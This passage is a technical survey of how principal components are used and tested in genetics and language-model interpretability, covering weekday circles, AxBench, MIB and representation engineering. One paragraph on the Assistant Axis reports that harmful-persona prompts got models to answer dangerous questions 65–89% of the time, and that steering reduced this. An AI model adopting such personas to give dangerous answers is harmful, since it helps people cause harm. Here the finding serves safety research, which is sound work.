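From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves in these maps as traces of particular migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that similar patterns arise without any particular migration event. They simulated a 31 × 31 grid of populations with the same constant migration rate everywhere and ran PCA on a 15 × 15 sample. In ten independent runs, PC1 was always a gradient across the map and PC2 a gradient at right angles to it, while PC3 was typically saddle-shaped and PC4 typically a mound or a bowl. The angle of the first gradient varied from run to run, but about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same PC1 and PC2, even though their histories were unrelated.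 The migrations Cavalli-Sforza proposed may still have happened, but the waves are weak evidence for them.

A component can be meaningful even when the mathematics determines its shape. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau, but the birds do not interbreed where the two ends meet, so their habitat is in effect a line. Novembre and Stephens found that PC1 of the birds' genetic data followed position along this line and PC2 followed distance from its middle, so that together they formed a horseshoe. PC1 was a useful measure of location, and PC2 mostly repeated that information in a curved form. In a simulation of 50 individuals spread along a line, a standard test classed 12 components as statistically significant, although the habitat had only one dimension. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues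 (2012) later built models that estimate genetic structure while correcting for the similarity of neighbouring populations.

### Circles for weekdays and months

The best-known curves in language models are circles for days and months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found them by grouping similar SAE directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and running PCA on the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in the right order. The circle usually appeared on PC2 and PC3, because PC1 measured how strongly the group was active.

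To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They took the first five principal components of the activations at the day's token and fitted a linear map from the five scores to points on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

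This is good evidence that the circle carries the starting day, but weaker evidence that the model adds two days by moving around the circle, because the intervention changes only where the calculation starts. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which models could represent cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle for the computation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

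### One variable on several components

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a quantity with many more values, the number of characters in the current line of text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track this count to break lines in text of a fixed width. The researchers found that the model represents the count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Families of sparse features divide up the curve, much as *place cells* in the brain each respond to one part of an animal's surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve as part of calculating where to break the line.

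A curve that represents a single number, such as a count, can need many components. Suppose 100 values lie on a ring and the dot product between two of them falls with their distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/200}$, so that values up to about 10 steps apart are clearly similar. By the formula for $\lambda_m$, the first three pairs of waves hold 55%, 30% and 11% of the variance, so it takes six components to hold 97% of the variance that this one variable produces. If the similarity extends only half as far, the model can tell neighbouring values apart more easily, but it takes about twelve components to hold 95%.

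None of these components represents a value or a range of values. If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, a day's score on one axis is the cosine of its angle from that axis. Tuesday and Sunday therefore have the same score on an axis that points at Monday, and both axes are needed to identify the day. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found slightly uneven spacing, with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. This is enough to make the two eigenvalues differ, but the directions of the axes then depend on small irregularities in the spacing rather than on the calendar.

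The angle and the distance from the centre are better coordinates for the plane. When Engels and colleagues moved activations to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encoded the day. The distance seems to reflect how certain the wording is. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and found that as the wording became less certain, activations moved inward along the line from the centre through one of the days. Activations were 21–27% closer to the centre for prompts that favoured neither day than for prompts that gave one day as definite.

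Another experiment from the same paper shows that one principal component can be interpretable on its own while two others have to be read together. For prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", differences between hours of the clock accounted for 99% of the variance along PC1, and differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance in the plane of PC2 and PC3.

### How to judge a curve

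Three checks help to tell a curve that a model uses from one that PCA would produce anyway:

1. Compare the plot with random data. Shuffling the labels shows whether the order could be due to chance. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so the curve needs a second comparison with random data that are as smooth as the real data.
2. Fit the curve to some of the data and predict where other examples will lie, including values that were not used in the fit.
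3. Move activations along the curve and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

The parabola from a random walk passes only the easiest of these comparisons, which is shuffling the steps' time labels. Shuffling turns the smooth path into a tangle, so the real plot looks special. But a new random walk gives the same parabola, and its principal components point in different directions. In 10,000 dimensions, a second walk with equal variation in every direction would have on average only 0.01% of its variance along the first walk's PC1, compared with 61% along its own. A pure random walk has no output to test, but for a real training run, one could set the network's parameters to points along the curve and check whether its behaviour changes at the turns.

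The weekday circle is stronger evidence because its calendar order is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven points on a circle can have 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. Gupta and colleagues confirmed for each of their fitted curves that the shortest loop through the seven average activations follows the calendar. The round shape adds no evidence when compared with smooth data, because any seven vectors with the same pattern of similarity would form the same circle.

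For the second check, Gupta and colleagues fitted the plane to a third of about 50,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, then examined the rest. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. They estimated this shift by putting each of the seven days into every excerpt and averaging the activations. Subtracting it reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clear clusters with few activations between them.

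Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days represent the time of day, since "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In a clearer test, they moved the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

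The interventions also suggest that the circle consists of seven separate states. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around it at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At a late layer the change was smoother, but activations there translate almost directly into word probabilities, so a smooth response may be weak evidence about the representation. Weekdays are also discrete, and curves for quantities such as colour could be continuous.

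## How single principal components score in tests on language models

Most published scores for principal components come from papers about another method that use PCA as a baseline, so the components tend to get less tuning than the paper's own method. Some benchmarks score descriptions of the leading components, some use one component to detect and promote a named concept, and some swap many components at once.

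### Automatic descriptions

In 2023 OpenAI published a method for automatically scoring descriptions of neurons, and researchers soon applied it to other directions in activation space, including the principal components of Pythia-70M's activations. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text dataset and found the 20 fragments on which a direction had the highest average activation. They gave GPT-4 five of these fragments, with the direction's value on each token, and it wrote a description such as "legal terminology". GPT-3.5 then used only the description to predict the values in five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones. The direction's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

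In one MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable. Later components scored no better than neurons, and a sparse dictionary scored higher than both. But the researchers scored only 40 to 150 directions for each method, starting with the highest-variance components, so they tested at most about 120 of the later components and left about 1,900 untested.

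The same researchers found a flaw in the score when they applied it to the residual stream. The correlation is calculated over high-scoring and random fragments together, so a description can do well just by telling the two groups apart. Suppose a direction's value is about 10 on every token of the high-scoring fragments and about 0 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If GPT-3.5 predicts exactly 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.98, although the description explains none of the differences between tokens in the same fragment. Some residual-stream directions showed this pattern, with high values throughout passages full of numbers. The sparse dictionary did no better than the raw coordinates on the combined score, but it did better when the researchers scored the two groups of fragments separately. The flaw may also favour leading principal components, since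 a direction that mainly separates one kind of document from another can have a large variance.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 150 features from each method, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In the early residual stream, their dictionary features were far more interpretable than principal components, ICA components, random directions or raw coordinates. By layer 4 the dictionary features were only comparable to ICA components, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. These averages again combined top and random fragments, so they don't show how well the descriptions predicted individual tokens.

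The procedure also suits sparse features better than principal components. A dictionary feature is zero on most tokens, because a negative bias and a cut-off at zero remove weak activations. A principal component has a positive or negative score on almost every token, but the procedure bases its description only on the positive end. If a component has cats at one end and cars at the other, the description "cats" leaves out the cars. In the first Pythia tests, dictionary features in the MLP still scored higher than neurons and random directions without the bias, and adding a similar bias and cut-off to the neurons and random directions made little difference. The researchers did not report this control for principal components. A fairer test would score the two ends of each component as separate features.

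According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores, so small differences between scores from different set-ups mean little.

### When the top examples mislead

A description based on top examples also depends on what the text collection happens to contain. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write suitable examples instead. The copy receives a direction $v$ and writes a text $x$. Its reward is

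$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$. Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the text.

One test used directions for 334 known concepts, each computed as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A judge model read eight texts for each direction and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time with specially written texts, but only 61.4% with the best matches from 10 million tokens of web text. A direction can therefore have a clear meaning that its top examples don't show. This may be why some components scored badly in the Pythia tests, where the top examples came from only about 3 million tokens. But for SAE features, an automatic describer did worse with specially written texts than with ordinary text.

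De Schamphelaere and colleagues list activations, SAE features, steering vectors, and the directions that small fine-tuned adapters read and write as directions their method can handle, but they do not list principal components. For adapters that respond to a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the generated texts named the theme when the researchers used the better sign of the reading direction. When they pooled both signs, 35% did, as one would expect if the wrong sign almost never produced the theme. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so one would have to generate texts for both ends and read them separately.

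### Detecting a named concept

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) started from concepts rather than directions. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from public descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Each method used these responses to find a direction, which then had to separate new passages with the concept from passages without it. Some of the passages without it were deliberately difficult, such as one mentioning a savings bank when the concept was river banks. A direction that responds to both senses of a word therefore loses points, which makes the benchmark a partial version of the one-concept test.

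The detection measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score, explained below, runs from 0 to 2. Both scores are averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
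| PC1 of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 of the passages with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA's detection score was 0.71 in both layers of the smaller model, but only 0.56 and 0.62 in the larger one. It classified passages much less accurately when only about 1% of them contained the concept, a rate closer to that of ordinary text. Wu and colleagues still call PCA's better-than-chance result impressive for an unsupervised method. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.914, so the task was easy for methods that could learn from labels.

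These scores are weak evidence about the principal components of ordinary text, because "PCA" in AxBench means the first principal component (PC1) of activations from the 72 responses that contain the concept. AxBench first subtracted the mean of those activations, which removed most of what they had in common. PC1 therefore can't capture a concept that shifts every token's activation equally. Even when the concept shifts only some tokens, PC1 will follow topic or wording instead if either varies more.

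The most variable direction was usually a poor detector of the concept, even when the sample included responses without the concept. Wu and colleagues report that including these responses made no significant difference, although it should help because the concept then varies between the two groups. The random-pairs method, which also uses both groups, runs PCA on the differences between randomly paired activations after rescaling each difference to length one. It did slightly better than ordinary PCA.

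PC1 is also at a disadvantage because its sign is arbitrary, and Wu and colleagues describe no step that uses the labels to choose it. If PC1 separated half of the concepts perfectly and the other half perfectly in reverse, its average AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Choosing the sign on the training examples would fix this without changing the axis.

The PCA method in AxBench also always used PC1, rather than choosing the component that worked best. For SAEs, choosing the feature that best separated the labelled training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing among the 2,304 principal components of a Gemma 2 2B layer in the same way might also give a much better score than PC1. AxBench shows that the most variable direction in a small set of texts is a poor detector of the concept they share, but it did not test whether a later component computed from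 ordinary text would detect that concept.

In Liu and Han's sparse probing comparison, based on SAEBench, PCA could use its best few components for each category. It still did worse than ICA, so being limited to PC1 does not fully explain PCA's weak results in detection.

### Steering towards a named concept

In AxBench's steering test, Wu and colleagues steered Gemma with each direction while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

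In steering, PC1 scored 0.105, less than half the score of the difference in means. It beat SAE features on 43% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. But linear probes, which were among the best detectors, scored only 0.098, so poor steering is not specific to PCA, and a good detector would not necessarily have steered better. PC1's sign may again have lowered its score, because adding a direction that points away from the concept cannot promote it.

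In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAE features did badly on the benchmark mainly because their descriptions were poor. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B that best predicted each tag. After filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag and tuned the steering strength for each.

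With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, and SAE features between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting remained better than both. Some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, and easier labels would not fully explain that. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that matched the concept.

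Their results concern only SAEs and steering, but the objection also applies to principal components. AxBench starts with a fixed list of concepts and looks for a direction for each, so a component that represents something outside the list cannot score well. To test components as candidate features, one would instead compute them on ordinary text, find the label that each one predicts best, and then steer with the component. The AxBench scores for PC1 do not show how well components would do on such a test.

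### Swapping components between two inputs

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one step of a computation. Their main tool is the *interchange intervention*, in which they run a model on two inputs, a base and a counterfactual, and record an activation from each. They then run the base input again, but replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from the counterfactual. If that part carries the variable they are looking for, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

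For example, the base might be 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. Only the first sum requires carrying a one. If someone replaces only the part that stores the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

With principal components, the replacement works as follows. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the activations for the base and the counterfactual, and let $S$ be the set of selected components. The new activation is

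$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i \in S} v_i v_i^\top (h_c - h_b),$$

so it has the counterfactual's scores on the selected components and the base's scores on all others. To choose $S$, the researchers train a mask that switches each component on or off, using example pairs for which they know the correct output after the swap. They train the same kind of mask on SAE features and on the raw coordinates of the activation. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the same supervision but learns the directions themselves, so it can pick any subspace. The simplest baseline replaces the whole activation.

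The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
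| Colour questions: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Addition: the carried one | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Cities: continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Cities: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Cities: language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

Principal components did best on multiple-choice science questions from a standard set of school-level problems, where they beat SAE features by 10 and 17 points in Llama and by 8 and 10 points in Gemma 2 2B. To succeed, a swap has to separate the answer's position from its letter. For example, if the counterfactual's answer is in second place and the researchers swap only the position, the model should give the letter that stands second in the base question. Replacing the whole activation often fails because it also brings over the counterfactual's letter.

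On questions about cities, changing the selected part of the activation should change the answer about a city's country, for example, but not its language. SAE features scored 1 to 3 points higher than principal components in all six comparisons across Llama and Gemma, although Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as generally the weakest choice apart from the whole activation. On the test for the carried one in addition problems, Gemma's results were at chance with every method and Llama's showed only faint signs of success, so this task provides little evidence about PCA. The models may not even use such a variable.

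The fifth task used the outputs of four attention heads in GPT-2 Small instead of the residual stream. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The variables are the repeated name and its position. The measure is the squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. Principal components had errors of 2.33 for the name and 2.24 for the position, almost the same as those of the raw coordinates (2.35 and 2.22). DAS had errors of 2.08 and 2.20.

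Across all tasks and models, principal components beat the raw coordinates in only 3 of 20 averages. Individual coordinates are supposed to have no special status in the residual stream, so this is a poor result for PCA as a way to find meaningful axes. A control with a randomly rotated basis and the same kind of mask would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from training the mask. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that PCA can beat SAEs in some localisation settings but generally does worse than simple supervised methods.

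### Too few examples for PCA

Principal components fail most clearly on the colour questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples were too few to compute good components. A sample of 110 activations has at most 109 components with nonzero variance, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If the mask could choose only among those 109, it could not replace any part of an activation outside their span.

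The scores fit this explanation. In all three models, replacing selected principal components was worse at moving the answer letter than replacing the whole activation, by 4 points in Gemma, 12 in Llama and 13 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. If the set of components were complete, a mask could match the whole-activation score by selecting all of them, so the lower scores suggest that the set was incomplete or that training found a poor mask.

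PCA also does better if one counts only the best layer for each variable. On the colour questions, its best layer reached 81% for the answer's position in Gemma and 74% in Llama, compared with 65% for SAE features in both models. Its low averages are thus partly due to failures in other layers. The best layer matters more than the average to someone who wants to find where a model stores a variable, although taking the maximum over many layers also favours lucky results.

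### Why a basis can pass where a single axis fails

PCA's results in MIB can be much better than in AxBench because a mask can combine many components. Suppose a concept's direction $u$ is spread evenly over 25 principal components, with a cosine of 0.2 to each. Suppose also that the concept moves activations by 4 units along $u$, that other variation has a standard deviation of about 1 along each component, and that the concept is too rare to affect which components PCA finds. A detector that uses $u$ then has an AUROC of 0.998. The concept moves activations by only $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ units along each component, so a detector that uses one component has an AUROC of 0.71. A mask that selects all 25 components captures the whole direction.

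Swapping 25 selected components also replaces everything else in their span. If the model stores the answer's position along $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and its letter along $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are principal components, no choice of components can separate the two. Selecting one component moves half of each variable, and selecting both moves everything. DAS can separate them because it can use the diagonal directions. A high score for PCA therefore means that some group of components contains most of the variable and not too much else. It doesn't mean that any single component in the group is meaningful, just as a good result for raw coordinates wouldn't mean that any single coordinate is.

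A mask that reaches a given accuracy with two components is much stronger evidence that individual components are interpretable features than a mask that needs 500 to reach the same accuracy. Sparse probing exposes this difference by limiting the classifier to a few components. AxBench allows exactly one, and the Pythia tests scored the leading components one at a time. A benchmark of components as features would have to report accuracy for several values of $k$, the number of components used, and compare it with the accuracy from random rotations of the same subspace.

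The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two entries for locating causal variables. Both came from one team and extended DAS with nonlinear functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler entry averaged 84% for a city's continent, 70% for its country and 72% for its language. No one entered an improved version of PCA, so the scores for principal components remained at 62%, 48% and 53%.

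The organisers warn that a very flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, because the method itself may learn to compute the variable. PCA carries less of this risk because its axes are computed without the correct outputs. But the mask is fitted using those outputs, and thousands of components allow a vast number of possible combinations. High accuracy on new examples makes it less likely that the mask merely fits its training pairs, but comparison with a random basis would be a better check.

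MIB's components also had an advantage that components of ordinary text would lack. MIB appears to have computed them from each task's own prompts, since it attributes the poor components for the colour questions to the small number of those questions. Multiple-choice questions with the same format differ systematically in only a few ways, including the position and letter of the answer, so these two may account for a much larger share of the variance than they would in ordinary web text.

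## Principal components of activations from designed prompts

Ordinary text varies in thousands of properties at once, and a principal component often mixes several of them. A researcher who writes the prompts can hold most of these properties fixed. For example, if two prompts differ only in whether they ask for an honest answer, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the topic and most of the wording. Principal components of such data are often easy to interpret, but they can also entirely miss the concept the prompts were designed to isolate.

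### Differences between paired prompts

Suppose each pair of prompts gives a difference $\delta = \mu + \varepsilon$. The vector $\mu$ is the concept's effect, which is the same for every pair. The noise $\varepsilon$ is everything else that differs within a pair, with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The cross terms average to zero, so

$$E[\delta\delta^\top] = \mu\mu^\top + \Sigma.$$

PCA without centring finds the eigenvectors of this matrix. Along $\mu$ the average square is $|\mu|^2 + s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in that direction. If the strongest noise direction is perpendicular to $\mu$ and has variance $\lambda$, PC1 can point along $\mu$ only if

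$$|\mu|^2 + s^2 > \lambda.$$

This condition is also sufficient if the noise along $\mu$ is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions. Otherwise PC1 tilts away from $\mu$.

Suppose four differences are (3, 4), (3, 4), (3, −4) and (3, −4). The concept always adds 3 along the first axis, and the noise is ±4 along the second. The average squared values along the two axes are 9 and 16, so PC1 lies along the noise axis. If the concept added 5 instead of 3, the first average would be 25, and PC1 would lie along the concept axis.

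Centring makes things worse because it subtracts the mean, (3, 0), which removes the concept and leaves only (0, 4), (0, 4), (0, −4) and (0, −4). The same would happen if the concept added 500 instead of 3. Standard PCA software centres by default, so someone who gives it a list of "honest minus dishonest" differences will get the main direction of the noise.

Reversing the sign of every other difference avoids this. The list becomes (3, 4), (−3, −4), (3, −4) and (−3, 4), which has mean zero, so centring removes nothing. The average squares are still 9 and 16, because $(-\delta)(-\delta)^\top = \delta\delta^\top$.

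Pairing helps only if the two prompts have something in common. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from activations with covariance $C$, then

$$E[(x-x')(x-x')^\top] = 2C,$$

which has the same eigenvectors as $C$. PCA on differences between random pairs is therefore ordinary PCA with twice the variance, which may be why random pairing helped so little in AxBench. Now suppose that topic has a variance of 25 along one direction and the concept moves activations by ±1 along another. Ordinary PCA finds the topic. If both prompts in each pair have the same topic, the topic cancels and the concept contributes a difference of 2.

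### Representation Engineering

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used PC1 of the differences between paired activations to look for truth in a model. Zou, Phan and colleagues generalized this in *Representation Engineering* (2023) into a method they call Linear Artificial Tomography. For a concept such as truthfulness, they put texts into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in each text, and record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as lying, they compare a prompt that calls for the behaviour with a reference prompt that does not. They run PCA on the differences between pairs of activations and use PC1 as a "reading vector", whose dot product with a new activation measures the concept.

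For behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference so that subtracting the mean does not remove the shared effect. For concepts, they do not need to know which text in a pair has more of the concept, so the differences already point in both directions.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reading vectors picked the right answer 57–61% of the time, averaged over three Llama 2 chat models. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time, and asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words was right 47% of the time. The gain over verbal ratings was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the ratings reached 50% and the reading vectors 50–54%. PCA itself used no labels, but the method needed a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer.

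A simpler alternative is to average the differences, which requires knowing which prompt in each pair has the concept. The average approaches $\mu$ as the number of pairs grows, however strong the noise is. In the example with four differences, it is exactly (3, 0). If the noise is stronger than the concept, adding pairs only aligns PC1 more closely with the noise. With labels, the difference of means is therefore usually safer, and it also did much better than PC1 in AxBench.

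PC1 has an advantage over the average difference when the labels are missing. If half of the differences point one way and half the other, their average is close to zero, but the signs don't affect PC1. PCA can also return several directions, which helps if a concept affects different pairs in different ways. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) presents PCA as the unsupervised option and a linear probe as the supervised one.

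Both methods can be inaccurate with few pairs. Zou and colleagues typically use 5 to 128 texts. Suppose the space has 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the concept's effect has length 10. The average of 100 differences then has a squared error of about 41, and its cosine with the true direction is about 0.84. PC1 does about equally well here because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

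### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed study of components from designed prompts. Chatbots normally answer as a helpful AI assistant but can also play other characters. The paper examines where the default character lies among the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers wrote five versions of instructions for each of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and combined each version with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model filtered out responses that did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over each role's remaining responses. They averaged full and partial role-playing separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total. Then they subtracted the mean role vector and ran PCA.

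This design removes much of the unwanted variation before PCA. Every role answers the same questions, so the content of the questions adds roughly the same amount to every role vector, and centring removes it. Centring also removes any shift that all the roles share, but this does no harm because the researchers were looking for differences among roles. Averaging over $n$ independent responses divides the variance of the remaining noise by $n$ and leaves those differences intact.

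It takes 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma's role vectors, 8 in Qwen's and 19 in Llama's. For each of the first three components, the table lists two of the roles nearest to each end.

| Model | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster / engineer, analyst | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer / evaluator, examiner | swarm, hive / procrastinator, amateur | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy |
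| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit / interpreter, tutor | avatar, egregore / teenager, amateur | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

To compare models, the researchers measured how closely each role vector aligned with a component and correlated these values between models. For PC1, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For PC2, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For PC3, it was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

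PC1 seems to measure how much a role resembles the default assistant. The model's average activation when it answered as itself was not among the role vectors, so its position is a fair check of this interpretation. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from one end of PC1. On the other nine leading components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

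The researchers also computed a contrast vector, the average default activation minus the average over fully played roles. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine of about 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the match. But at a cosine of 0.71, half of the contrast vector's squared length lies outside PC1. PC1 depends only on how the roles differ from one another, not on how they differ from the default.

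Most of the steering experiments used the contrast vector. In one, the models played 50 roles close to the assistant, such as an economist or a debugger. When asked where it came from, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, even when told to be an economist. After steering away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma. In another experiment, 1,100 prompts used a harmful persona to get the models to answer dangerous questions, and succeeded 65–89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much less common.

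Steering with PC1 had similar effects in both experiments. *Activation capping* changes an activation only when its score along a chosen direction falls below a threshold. Capping along the contrast vector reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of general ability. Capping along PC1 reduced them less in both models tested.

The researchers recommend the contrast vector because PC1 may not have the same meaning in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, the default assistant was not at one end of PC1, and steering with PC1 gave ambiguous results.

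In the three main models, the interpretation of PC1 is unusually well supported, because it predicted where a new activation would lie and steering changed behaviour accordingly. The interpretations of PC2 and PC3 have much less support. They come from reading lists of roles, and the researchers say that steering experiments would be needed to understand these components better.

### Emotions and word meanings

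Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found similarly readable components for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They then removed some components of neutral text from the resulting vectors and ran PCA. PC1 explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 explained 15% and separated calm, reflective emotions from intense ones.

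Psychologists often describe human emotions with the same two dimensions, *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, PC1 had a correlation of 0.81 with valence and PC2 had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. In some layers, however, arousal was a mixture of PC2 and PC3.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the result very surprising, because they expect a simple text-embedding model would show similar structure if given the stories, or perhaps even the emotion words alone. The correlations are therefore good evidence that people can describe the components, but weak evidence that Claude uses them. The steering experiments used vectors for individual emotions. Adding the "blissful" vector to descriptions of activities raised Claude's preference for them by 212 points on the Elo scale used in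 chess, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These two emotions differ in more than valence, so the experiment does not isolate PC1.

A principal subspace matched human judgements of word meaning better than its individual axes did. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a survey in which people rated 360 words on 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions capture most of the variation in such ratings: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. For each scale, Kozlowski and Boutyline computed a direction in the model by averaging the differences within ten pairs of opposite words, then ran PCA on the 32 directions.

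The first three components explained more than 45% of the variance in Llama 3.2 3B and more than 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the 32 directions had been perpendicular and equally long, any three components would have explained about 9%. The subspace of the first three components closely matched the corresponding subspace from the human survey, but only PC1, which contrasts good with bad, matched well individually. Labelling PC2 "strong–weak" because psychologists had found that dimension in people could therefore easily be wrong, despite the similarity of the subspaces.

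Steering also confirmed that the scales overlap in the model. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word along one scale, the model's ratings of the word on other scales shifted too, and the shifts were larger for scales whose directions were more similar to the first scale's. For example, moving "piano" toward "beautiful" would tend to make the model rate it as softer.

### Choosing a component with labels

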